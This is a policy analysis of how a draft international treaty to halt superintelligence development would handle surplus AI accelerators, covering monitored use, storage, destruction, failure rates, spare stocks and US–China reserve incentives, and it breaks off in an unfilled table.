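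The main evidence of what an agreement might do with surplus accelerators is therefore a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains its full text and a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, still presents the treaty as a draft, for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later.

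The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it could be done safely, which might take decades. States would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body would coordinate the inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Companies could still run existing AI models, but many of the accelerators they had bought for large training runs might have no permitted use.

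### Bringing accelerators to declared sites

Article V covers any cluster of accelerators with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. The time that *n* of them would need to reach the prohibited level is then:

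*10²⁴ / (n × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹ / n seconds*

Sixteen H100s would take two years, which makes a secret violation impractical. A data center with 100,000 would take less than three hours.

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to find every cluster above the threshold and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they were and be monitored there, while owners of small clusters would have to move them. The state would give the technical body a register listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its accelerators, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. To move any accelerators, the state would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Private owners could keep their accelerators, or governments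 could buy them.

The 120-day deadline is optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to begin on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s and by day 100 for clusters of more than 100 H100s, but they allow two years for the smallest clusters. The delay would leave relatively few accelerators uncounted, since most are in a small number of large facilities.

Accelerators already in storage could be a bigger gap. Intelligence agencies can find a working data center by its heat and power consumption, but an accelerator in a crate gives off no heat and uses no power. To find a hidden store, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and smuggling investigations. The draft's appendix estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

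### Use, storage or destruction

Under the draft, an accelerator could stay in monitored use, remain switched off, or be destroyed. The table shows when each would happen and what would then hinder breakout, meaning a rush to build superintelligence before the other parties could respond.

| Fate | When it applies | Value to the owner | Obstacle to breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use under monitoring | Inspectors can confirm that no prohibited training is taking place | Running existing models and approved smaller training runs | Detection, and action by other states |
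| Storage, switched off | Inspectors cannot confirm this | None until monitoring improves | The same, plus the time needed to restart |
| Destruction | The owner gives up the accelerator, or the state leaves the treaty and does not hand it over | None | The state must make or buy new ones |

The storage provision is in Article VII, which requires continuous checks on how each declared cluster is used. Inspectors could watch in person, install cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a sample of the owner's declared work. If the technical body decided these methods could not rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

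This storage is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues expect engineers to need another two to five years to develop monitoring devices that are built into accelerators and can resist tampering by a government. They think adding devices to existing accelerators could take only one to two years if inspectors already knew where the accelerators were. An owner might therefore switch off a cluster for a few years and then return it to permitted use.

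The draft does not define "surplus," but under Article V, an accelerator that is broken, defective, surplus or otherwise out of service counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. An owner could not destroy accelerators without supervision, or salvage and sell their parts without permission. Without these rules, a state could report working accelerators as scrap, or repair broken ones and use them at a secret site.

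New START stopped counting a warhead once it left its missile for storage. Under the MIRI draft, moving an accelerator into storage would change only its location in the register. The total would fall only after the accelerator was certified as destroyed, so a state could not report a reduction that it could easily reverse.

### Why the draft does not destroy them all

Scher and colleagues considered destroying every accelerator. They acknowledged that if states also gave up the factories that make them, a country that later broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. If the accelerators still existed, that country might need very little time.

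One proposed agreement would keep accelerators for three reasons. They can run existing AI services that people find useful, a treaty that preserved those services would be easier to agree on, and inspectors could probably track the hardware and check its use. *If you can't trust then verify* makes a similar case by comparing AI to nuclear power, which states permit under inspection because it has benefits as well as dangers.

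This approach depends on bringing accelerators together at declared sites. Current accelerators lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring, so inspectors must be able to reach them. For now, Scher and colleagues consider consolidation the only feasible option short of destroying all existing stocks.

The draft's reasons do not include insurance, and no article provides for setting accelerators aside in case others fail or the treaty collapses. The first reason, the usefulness of AI services, supports permitted use much better than storage. A switched-off accelerator runs no services, but it could still shorten a breakout. Storing it makes sense if inspectors are likely to approve its use within a few years, or if its owner would accept a shutdown but not its destruction. Otherwise, the draft's own reasoning favors destruction, unless the accelerator is worth keeping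 as insurance.

### Limits on production and withdrawal

Article VI would require monitoring of accelerators from their manufacture until their installation at a declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. The Executive Council could also limit annual production to the number needed for replacing aging accelerators and for modest expansion. The stated purpose of the limit is to prevent "stockpiling that would reduce the time required" to build superintelligence after leaving the treaty.

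The draft therefore relies on factories for replacements, as the 2001 Nuclear Posture Review proposed for warheads. This is more practical for accelerators because their factories, unlike the American warhead plants, are already running. However, almost all of the most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a reason to limit total computing power. It models a pause between two leading AI powers in which both obey the rules but their computing power keeps growing. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's frozen position. After two years of growth it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less time to respond. That time falls below the model's critical value for a voluntary agreement after about 19 months. Stored accelerators would add to the danger if the trailing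 country could switch them on before anyone reacted.

The draft also tries to prevent a state from leaving with its accelerators. Article XV would require a state to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, it would have to send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. If a state broke the rules without withdrawing, Article XI would let the council order it to surrender hardware. If other states had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, Article XII would let them sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize accelerators or destroy them by military force, though they should normally try measures such as sanctions first.

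These rules remove the legal right to keep a reserve after withdrawal, but a state that expelled the inspectors would still have its accelerators until someone took or disabled them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and moving important facilities to third countries. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

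The two leading powers would be the hardest to control. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected secret site on its territory. The other could still take protective action alone, but that would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers.

### Storage in other proposals

An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), gives storage a more distinct role. Baker asked whether inspectors could track advanced accelerators with methods that had worked in nuclear arms control. In his hypothetical system, accelerators suitable for data centers would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites or destruction facilities, or briefly in transit between them. He described the system to show that it was feasible and did not recommend it as policy.

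At a storage site, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those accelerators. They would also look for undeclared accelerators and signs of tampering, and cameras would record the site between visits. Inspectors would check the building's design because a store could secretly operate as a data center. Each accelerator would have to stay for a minimum period after delivery, so that the operator could not explain a missing one by claiming to have just shipped it out.

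Random checks can work well with a small sample. Suppose a site should hold 100,000 accelerators and 1,000 are missing. Each serial number that inspectors pick has a 99 percent chance of belonging to an accelerator that is still there, so with 230 picks the chance of discovering the theft is:

*1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90*

If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need about 2,300 picks for the same chance. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited training level in about 12 days, and 100 could reach it in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to check often, as well as check many accelerators each time.

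The number of stolen accelerators needed to pose a danger could also fall. In recent years, better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third of the previous year's number. If that continued, a third as many stolen accelerators would be enough a year later, and inspectors would need about three times as many picks to find the theft. The MIRI draft bans much research on algorithms partly for this reason. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the policies in eight proposals for verifying a treaty or creating an "off switch" for AI. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing the paper, suggests that each of these policies may have a point at which training runs become too small to police.

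Baker saw storage as a possible substitute for supervised destruction. If owners had to store old accelerators long enough before destroying them, the accelerators would be unusable or obsolete by the time anyone could divert them. This works only if new accelerators keep improving. The MIRI draft would ban research on faster or more efficient accelerators, so old ones would remain competitive for longer and supervised destruction would be safer than storage.

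*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check each other's AI work. In one accounting method, a data center records what each known accelerator does, and inspectors verify the records. The center must then show that the unexplained hours would be too few for a prohibited training run. An accelerator that inspectors know was off adds no unexplained hours, so storage is much easier to verify than use, where inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden work without learning the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart also want governments to start centralizing and tracking existing accelerators early.

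The August 2026 article in AI Frontiers favors a simpler approach, in which the United States and China would give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. If auditors could see what the companies were doing, a slowdown might not require switching off many accelerators. But auditing companies would protect less against a secret government project, which is one reason the MIRI draft tracks the hardware itself.

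### A reserve that rivals can inspect

The United States decided alone how many warheads to keep in reserve, and other countries could not inspect them. Under the MIRI draft, rivals would know how many accelerators were in storage, where they were and, in most cases, their serial numbers. They would learn of any planned move two weeks in advance, and inspectors at the site would notice if the owner switched the accelerators on. Inspecting accelerators would also reveal fewer secrets than inspecting warheads, because accelerators are commercial products and a switched-off one is not processing anyone's data.

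Joint monitoring could also ease Péczeli's worry that a rival cannot tell spare warheads from those stored to enlarge the force. A treaty could require an owner to hand over a broken accelerator for certified destruction before taking a replacement out of storage. The number in use would stay the same, and the other parties could confirm it.

The same monitoring would make stored accelerators a weaker safeguard against a hostile rival, because the rival would know exactly where they were and would have early warning of any attempt to use them. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage of consolidation, since accelerators at a few known sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

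## Whether technical failure justifies storing accelerators

The MIRI draft calls for storing some accelerators, but not as spares. A government could still ask for spares because accelerators break. The case for keeping spare warheads in case of technical failure depends on four conditions: the United States has few warhead types, cannot fully test them, can barely make new ones, and wants a set number of them working. No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to discuss whether these conditions hold for accelerators, so the comparison below is inferred from engineering data.

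### The four conditions

| Condition | Warheads | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Few types | Seven types, and few can replace one another | Few suppliers, with some parts in common |
| No full test | No nuclear explosion since 1992 | Owners can run every unit at full load |
| No production | New pits only in very small numbers | Factories are running, but each model goes out of production |
| A fixed minimum | Military plans require a set number | Capacity falls in proportion to the units lost |

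**Testing** is the clearest difference between warheads and accelerators. Daily use fully tests an accelerator in a data center. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) describes two further checks in Google's Ironwood chip. One runs test patterns through the arithmetic units at the factory, before the chip enters service, and during operation. The other repeats a random sample of calculations in idle moments and has found defective units that every other check missed. Google takes these units out of service and repairs them.

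Such checks are necessary because a faulty accelerator may keep running and return wrong numbers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that numerical errors interrupted a large training job at Meta 37 times. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, though some investigations took several days. By contrast, nobody could have found the W80's weakness in the cold without exploding one.

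**Capacity** also falls gradually as accelerators fail. An Ironwood system has 9,216 chips in 144 racks, and optical switches can route around a broken rack. Four large jobs need 128 racks, leaving 16 as substitutes. A single training job is more fragile, because one failed GPU usually stops all the others. But an agreement would ban the largest training runs, and a company that lost a tenth of the accelerators running its existing models could keep running them by serving fewer users or answering more slowly.

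The small number of types is the condition that fits accelerators best. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only a handful of companies make it. Accelerators from rival companies may therefore contain the same memory. If that memory were defective, they would fail together, like two warhead types with a common component.

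### How often accelerators fail

While training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Newer data from Salpekar and colleagues cover a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. GPU memory was the largest single cause, accounting for 155 of 678 interruptions, while faults in the GPU's computing circuits caused 50.

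Most interruptions do not involve a broken accelerator. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean software company Lablup, reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. In ten of them, the GPU's driver recorded an error code for which Nvidia prescribes restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, so counting incidents exaggerates how many servers are faulty.

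Meta's data still allow a rough estimate of permanent losses. The rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day is 0.84 per server a year, or about 0.10 per GPU if each server holds eight, as Lablup's do. Faults in the GPU itself caused about 32 percent of the interruptions, and another 18 percent came from a category that mixes GPUs with storage drives. If every GPU fault had ruined a different GPU, Meta would have lost between 3 and 5 percent of its GPUs a year.

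This estimate could be too high, because many of the GPUs probably worked again after a reset or repair. It could also be too low, because the table of interruptions leaves out malfunctioning GPUs that Meta removed before they could stop a job. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which implies a rate almost three times as high and, by the same method, yearly losses of 9 to 14 percent.

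Other published figures are harder to use. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent after engineers dealt with recurring faults. Neither rate separates dead accelerators from other broken equipment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, gives each cause's share of failures but states that these shares do not measure how often failures occur.

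Error rates also differ between accelerator generations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

The highest estimate of lasting failures comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which assumes that 30 percent of computing hardware fails each year. The rate comes from Titan, a supercomputer whose GPUs had a manufacturing defect, but it looks too high even for Titan. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, count 4,220 failures of the two main kinds among 19,319 older GPUs, or 22 percent over the machine's life of almost seven years. At 30 percent a year, about 70 percent would have failed within four years. Titan's operators replaced thousands of GPUs before they could fail,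 but mostly after those first four years.

A loss of 5 percent a year is therefore a reasonable working figure, though nobody appears to have measured it directly.

### How many spares a production halt would require

Suppose an agreement permits the use of 100,000 accelerators, 5 percent fail for good each year, and no factory makes new ones for five years. If *N* is the number in use, *f* the share that fails each year and *T* the length of the halt in years, then:

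*spares = N × f × T = 100,000 × 0.05 × 5 = 25,000*

Without spares, about 77,000 accelerators would still be working after five years. If failures are independent, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 160, so a few hundred extra spares would cover it. Uncertainty about the failure rate matters far more.

| Share lost each year | Source of the rate | Spares for five years |
|---|---|---|
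| 3–5% | Meta's interruptions per server | 15,000–25,000 |
| 9–14% | Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 45,000–70,000 |
| 30% | GATE's figure from Titan | 150,000 |

The failure rate may also change with age. New clusters often have many early failures, as BlueLM's did, and Titan's GPUs became much less reliable after about three years. Google assumes a six-year life when it spreads out the emissions from making its chips, and accelerators that were already two years old would pass that age during a five-year halt. If technicians could repair half of the failed units, only 12,500 spares would be needed, although a halt that covered memory chips would cut off a vital supply of parts.

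The owner needs so many spares almost entirely because of the halt in production. If factories kept working and a replacement took six months to arrive, the owner would need 2,500 spares. Data centers already have margins of this size or larger. Lablup's cluster held 3 of its 63 servers in reserve, almost 5 percent, and Google's 16 substitute racks are 11 percent of an Ironwood system.

The draft treaty would let monitored factories make replacements, so it would not normally create a need for stored spares. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete halt in chip production as the worst case. Governments could impose a halt because few factories make advanced chips, memory and the machines for producing them. But the same concentration makes it possible to monitor every new chip, so a halt should be unnecessary. Events outside the agreement, such as a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, could also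 halt production, and that possibility is the best argument for storing some spares in advance.

These are ordinary spares, like the extra Sentinel missiles, and their number depends on the yearly failure rate and the length of the halt. The Sandia minimum for warheads, *N*/(*k* − 1), uses neither and depends instead on the number of types, *k*. For 100,000 accelerators of three equally common types, it would require 50,000 in storage, however long the halt lasted. The calculation for ordinary failures gives 25,000 for any number of types.

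Unlike the warhead reserve, the stock of spare accelerators also has an end date. It shrinks by about 5,000 a year as the owner uses the spares, and the parties could require the owner to destroy any left when production resumes.

### What happens to accelerators in storage

The calculation assumes that spares do not deteriorate. If 1 percent of the stored accelerators also failed each year, the owner would need about 600 more. No published study appears to have measured how accelerators age when they are switched off for years.

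Titan provides a little indirect evidence that an idle accelerator may continue to age if it is still plugged in. Wang, Oral and colleagues report in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that its defective GPU boards could fail without doing any work, as long as current was present. Cutting the power should slow damage caused by current or heat, but some corrosion needs neither, so a storage site would also need clean, dry air.

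The owner can check whether stored accelerators still work by switching some on. Inspectors would have to limit this, since 25,000 H100s running together for an hour would perform 9 × 10²² operations, 9 percent of what a prohibited training run requires. They could have the owner test a few at a time, disconnected from the rest. Over a year or two the owner could test every spare, which the weapons laboratories cannot do with warheads.

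An owner might prefer to use the extra accelerators from the start instead of storing them. If 5 percent failed each year, it would need to start with about 129,000 to have 100,000 left after five years. This would provide more computing power in the early years and reveal faulty units immediately. Storage needs fewer accelerators and is easier to verify. The choice depends on whether the other parties would accept 29,000 more accelerators in monitored use.

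### Titan's corroding resistors

Accelerators can also share a defect. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each server. It was more reliable than expected until mid-2015. Failures then rose, peaking at 12 servers a day, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*.

By late 2016 engineers had traced the failures to a resistor on the GPU boards that lacked protection against sulfur. The GPU chips themselves were sound. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor until it stopped conducting, and the only remedy was to replace the board. The fault closely resembles the corrosion in the W47's safety device.

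Nvidia no longer made the K20X, so the laboratory could not simply order 18,688 new ones. Nvidia predicted which boards would fail next from their age, position in the room and exposure to heat, and at the peak more than 90 percent of failures were on boards it had identified. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 boards with ones that were "either located or manufactured." It left the rest in service and changed its scheduling software so that the largest jobs were more likely to get the new boards. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 servers would average 11 hours between failures on old boards alone and 57 hours on new ones. Titan stayed in service until August 2019.

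Titan therefore did useful work throughout, even though it had a defect across a generation of boards, no regular production and no reserve of another type. One reason is that the boards did not all fail at once. Even at the peak rate of 12 a day, failures would have taken a month to disable 2 percent of the machine. Operators also saw every failure as it happened, whereas a warhead can be a dud for years before anyone opens it.

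Spare K20X boards would have contained the same resistor, but they might have helped anyway. Many of the failures came after about three and a half years of service, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* links them to heat and use. A board stored cool and unpowered for those years might have lasted until Titan closed. This is uncertain, because nobody is known to have stored boards this way and counted the failures. If so, spare accelerators of the same type can protect against some shared defects, unlike spare warheads of the same type.

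Some shared defects can be repaired without replacing the hardware. Before Titan's GPUs began to corrode, workers found that about 20,000 connectors between its processors had too much gold on their pins, which made the solder crack. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported that workers were re-soldering hundreds of connectors a week. Salpekar and colleagues describe a fault in the firmware, or built-in software, of storage drives at Meta that left drives unable to record data. A firmware fault resembles the failure of a warhead type more than corrosion does, because it could disable a whole generation of accelerators in a day. But engineers can often correct it with an update, and a stored accelerator with the same firmware would need the update too.

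### When inspectors stop trusting a generation

Under an international agreement, accelerators that work perfectly could also become unusable if the information they report could no longer be trusted. Future accelerators may contain features that report their location or activity. Scher and Thiergart explain that a remote location check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If every accelerator of one generation protected its key in the same way, a single successful attack could cast doubt on the reported locations of all of them.

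This would resemble a type failure more closely than Titan's corrosion did. It could happen overnight, it would affect new and old units equally, and spares of the same generation would be useless. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would bar owners from running accelerators that inspectors cannot verify, so owners might have to immediately shut down a generation that made up 60 percent of permitted use, even though the hardware still worked.

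However, the parties could restore trust without replacing the hardware. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technical checks, so inspectors could return to the site, count the accelerators and install cameras. They could also restrict the data connections between groups of accelerators, which would make a large training run impractical but still let each group run models that answer users' questions. As a longer-term fix, engineers could attach a separate security processor to each accelerator, and Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years.

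An agreement that kept inspectors at every site would lose little if one feature failed. The danger is greater if governments rely on remote monitoring and withdraw the inspectors. Even then, keeping trained inspectors ready would probably be cheaper than storing tens of thousands of accelerators, and would not add to the risk of breakout.

### When another type would help

Stored accelerators of a second type are useful only if the surviving ones cannot do the essential work. Warhead planners usually treat every lost weapon as one to replace. The owner of accelerators can take some away from entertainment or advertising and give them to hospitals. If *E* is the number needed for essential services and *n* the number in use of the type that fails, the owner needs this many of other types in storage:

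*stored accelerators = E − (N − n)*

An owner might have 100,000 accelerators in use, 60,000 of them of one type, and need 50,000 for essential services. If the common type failed, 40,000 would remain, so the owner would need 10,000 in storage. If the 100,000 were instead divided equally among three types, the failure of any one type would leave about 67,000, and the owner would need none in storage. A more even mix of accelerators could therefore replace a reserve.

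The replacements would also have to run the same services. Programs tuned for Nvidia's GPUs need adaptation before they run well on Google's TPUs, and the two may need different racks, cooling and connections. Google could not use its third-generation TPU system until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables. It can start later systems one rack of 64 chips at a time. A reserve of another type of chip should therefore consist of complete racks with working software rather than loose chips.

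If factories are running, new production is usually better than a reserve. The manufacturer can correct the defect, and only a few of Titan's newer GPUs had failed by the end of the period covered by Min and colleagues' data. New models may also be much faster. Google's 2025 Ironwood chip has about five times the peak 16-bit speed of its 2023 TPU v5p, so 2,000 Ironwood chips could replace 10,000 stored v5p chips. Designing, making and installing a new accelerator takes two to three years, according to Jouppi and colleagues, but a factory could increase its output of an existing model sooner.

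The draft treaty would weaken this advantage by banning research into better accelerators and limiting production. If factories could make only 5,000 a year, replacing 60,000 accelerators would take 12 years. An agreement with such a limit would need an emergency clause that let factories make more if a whole generation of accelerators failed, in exchange for the certified destruction of the failed units.

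That clause would work only if the factories could still expand production. After years of low demand, manufacturers might close the lines that make high-bandwidth memory or assemble accelerators, much as the United States closed its warhead plants in the 1990s. Factories that make the processors would be less likely to close, since they also supply phones and ordinary computers. If the specialized lines did close, the case for storing a second type of accelerator would become much stronger, and negotiators would have to compare the cost of keeping those lines open with the risk of storing more accelerators.

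## Whether a hostile turn justifies storing accelerators

A government that signs an AI agreement risks falling behind if a rival withdraws or cheats. If it has stored its surplus accelerators instead of destroying them, it can switch them on again and try to catch up without first buying or making new ones. This argument applies the geopolitical rationale for the warhead reserve to accelerators. It is largely inference, because Scher and colleagues do not give insurance against a rival as a reason for letting accelerators survive. The figures for production and growth come from published estimates, but the comparisons with warheads are inferred.

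Unlike an open withdrawal, secret cheating may give no warning, and stored accelerators are no help until someone discovers the cheating. In nuclear arms control, Baker found no known major failure by the strongest inspection systems. But an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. An AI agreement would probably also begin with weak inspections, and some accelerators are already hard to trace. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. Fear of a rival's hidden accelerators is therefore reasonable, especially in the first years of an agreement.

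### How a stored accelerator returns to use

A party that obeyed the MIRI draft could not use its store as insurance, because it would have to give up its accelerators before its withdrawal took effect. An agreement meant to provide insurance would need a clause releasing stored accelerators if another party defected, and a rule for who decides whether a party has defected. If the Executive Council decided, the accused power could block the finding. If each party judged for itself, a party that wanted to leave could accuse its rival as a pretext.

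The owner then has to recover the accelerators. If they are in its own data center, this could take hours, since the owner only has to send the inspectors home and remove any seals. If they are in another country, the host may refuse to return them. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for this step. The draft normally requires 14 days' notice before accelerators are moved, but an owner that moves them in an emergency "for safety or security reasons" need only report the move as soon as practicable. A party that wanted to recover its accelerators quickly could abuse that exception.

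The next requirement is power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity, enough for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that rate of roughly 1.1 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s would need about 110 megawatts, and older models would need more for the same computing power. An idle data center still has its cooling plant and its grid connection, unless the utility has given the power to someone else. A country that stored its accelerators in a warehouse would need a building with both ready for them, just as stored warheads need missiles with room to carry them.

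Accelerators in crates also need racks and network cables. The closest published figure for how long this work takes comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 to turn delivered hardware into a service customers paid for, and only weeks by late 2025. CoreWeave's staff did this work constantly and with new equipment, so a crew that had not built a cluster for five years and was working with old parts would probably be slower.

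The time needed to get software and staff ready is harder to estimate. A training run can fail even when the accelerators work. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their draft would restrict. After several years under such a ban, many of them would be out of practice or in other jobs.

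Returning stored accelerators to use would take perhaps one to four months if their data center is intact, and a year or more if the owner has to find power and a building. With an intact data center, this would be at least as fast as loading a submarine with reserve warheads and much faster than loading the Minuteman force. Training on 100,000 H100s would then take about 116 days for a run a thousand times the draft's limit. A party with a well-kept store might need five to eight months in total to produce a new leading model.

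### Which country would need a reserve most

The United States stored warheads partly because it had stopped making them in 1992, while Russia could still produce them in large numbers. By the same reasoning, stored accelerators should be most valuable to the country with the weaker chip industry, which is currently China by a wide margin.

Epoch AI expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much faster, so Epoch AI converted both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated arithmetic speed.

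| Year and source of Huawei's memory chips | Huawei, H100-equivalents | Nvidia, H100-equivalents | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese-made only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese-made | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |
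| 2030, optimistic case for Chinese-made | 12–18 million | no estimate | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Of the 1.5 million accelerators, only about 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, and the rest would depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled.

These estimates leave out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, but those companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. The estimates also leave out much American output. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei was expected to make all year.

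*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the gap even higher, claiming that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's total for Huawei also puts China far behind, but it is hard to reconcile with this claim, because 100 times that total would be 88 million H100-equivalents. The claim does fit Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output if it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which would be nearly 200 times less than Nvidia's in 2026.

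The difference in production rates matters most when a country has to replace accelerators it has destroyed. At 2026 rates, Nvidia would take about 16 days to make the equivalent of 1 million H100s, and Huawei would take about 14 months. If relations broke down, a store of that size would therefore save China far more time than it would save the United States.

Chinese firms have already behaved as this reasoning predicts. Before American export controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, they stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend accelerators. This was a reserve against a hostile turn by the United States, although the firms held components instead of finished accelerators and began using them almost at once. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. Because China is so short of computing power, it would lose a lot by leaving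 accelerators idle. It might therefore value a reserve highly and still prefer to keep its accelerators in permitted use.

Imports cannot replace a reserve, because they can stop. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power because official Nvidia exports paused after Washington tightened its controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If China bought those chips and destroyed some before relations worsened, it could not quickly replace them.

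The American position is less secure than Nvidia's output suggests, because a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips from TSMC. Production would then halt at the same time as the hostile turn, and stored accelerators would be worth much more than 16 days of output. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a study that modeled a shock to Taiwan's chip industry and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers chips used throughout the economy, so it is weak evidence about accelerators in particular, but it does suggest that a war over Taiwan would hurt both countries' supplies.

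The comparison with warheads is less close because the United States had a very large stock of warheads despite its weaker warhead industry, while China has both a weaker chip industry and a smaller stock of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, and 72 percent to the United States. If both countries stored the same share of their accelerators and later restarted them, the United States would again have about seven times as much computing power as China.

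China would still do better under that arrangement than if both countries destroyed their accelerators and kept their factories. Even if American buyers received only 72 percent of Nvidia's output, the United States would add about 19 times as much computing power each year as Huawei could supply, before counting Google's TPUs. Mutual destruction would therefore move the American advantage toward at least 19 to one, compared with seven to one under mutual storage. This assumes that an agreement had left both countries' factories running at 2026 rates and that Taiwan's factories were still supplying American companies.

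### How quickly a reserve loses value

A warhead from 1978 is still useful because nobody has multiplied the world's arsenals since then. The stock of accelerators has been growing so fast that a reserve could soon be too small to matter. If a party stores a share *s* of the world's computing power, and the world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the stored share after *T* years is:

*s / g^T*

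The store stays the same size while the world's total stock of AI computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025. In October 2026 it reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

Suppose a party stores accelerators with 10 percent of the world's computing power. The table shows what its share would be later if the world's computing power grew at that rate, grew modestly under an agreement, or did not grow.

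| Years in storage | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 20% a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
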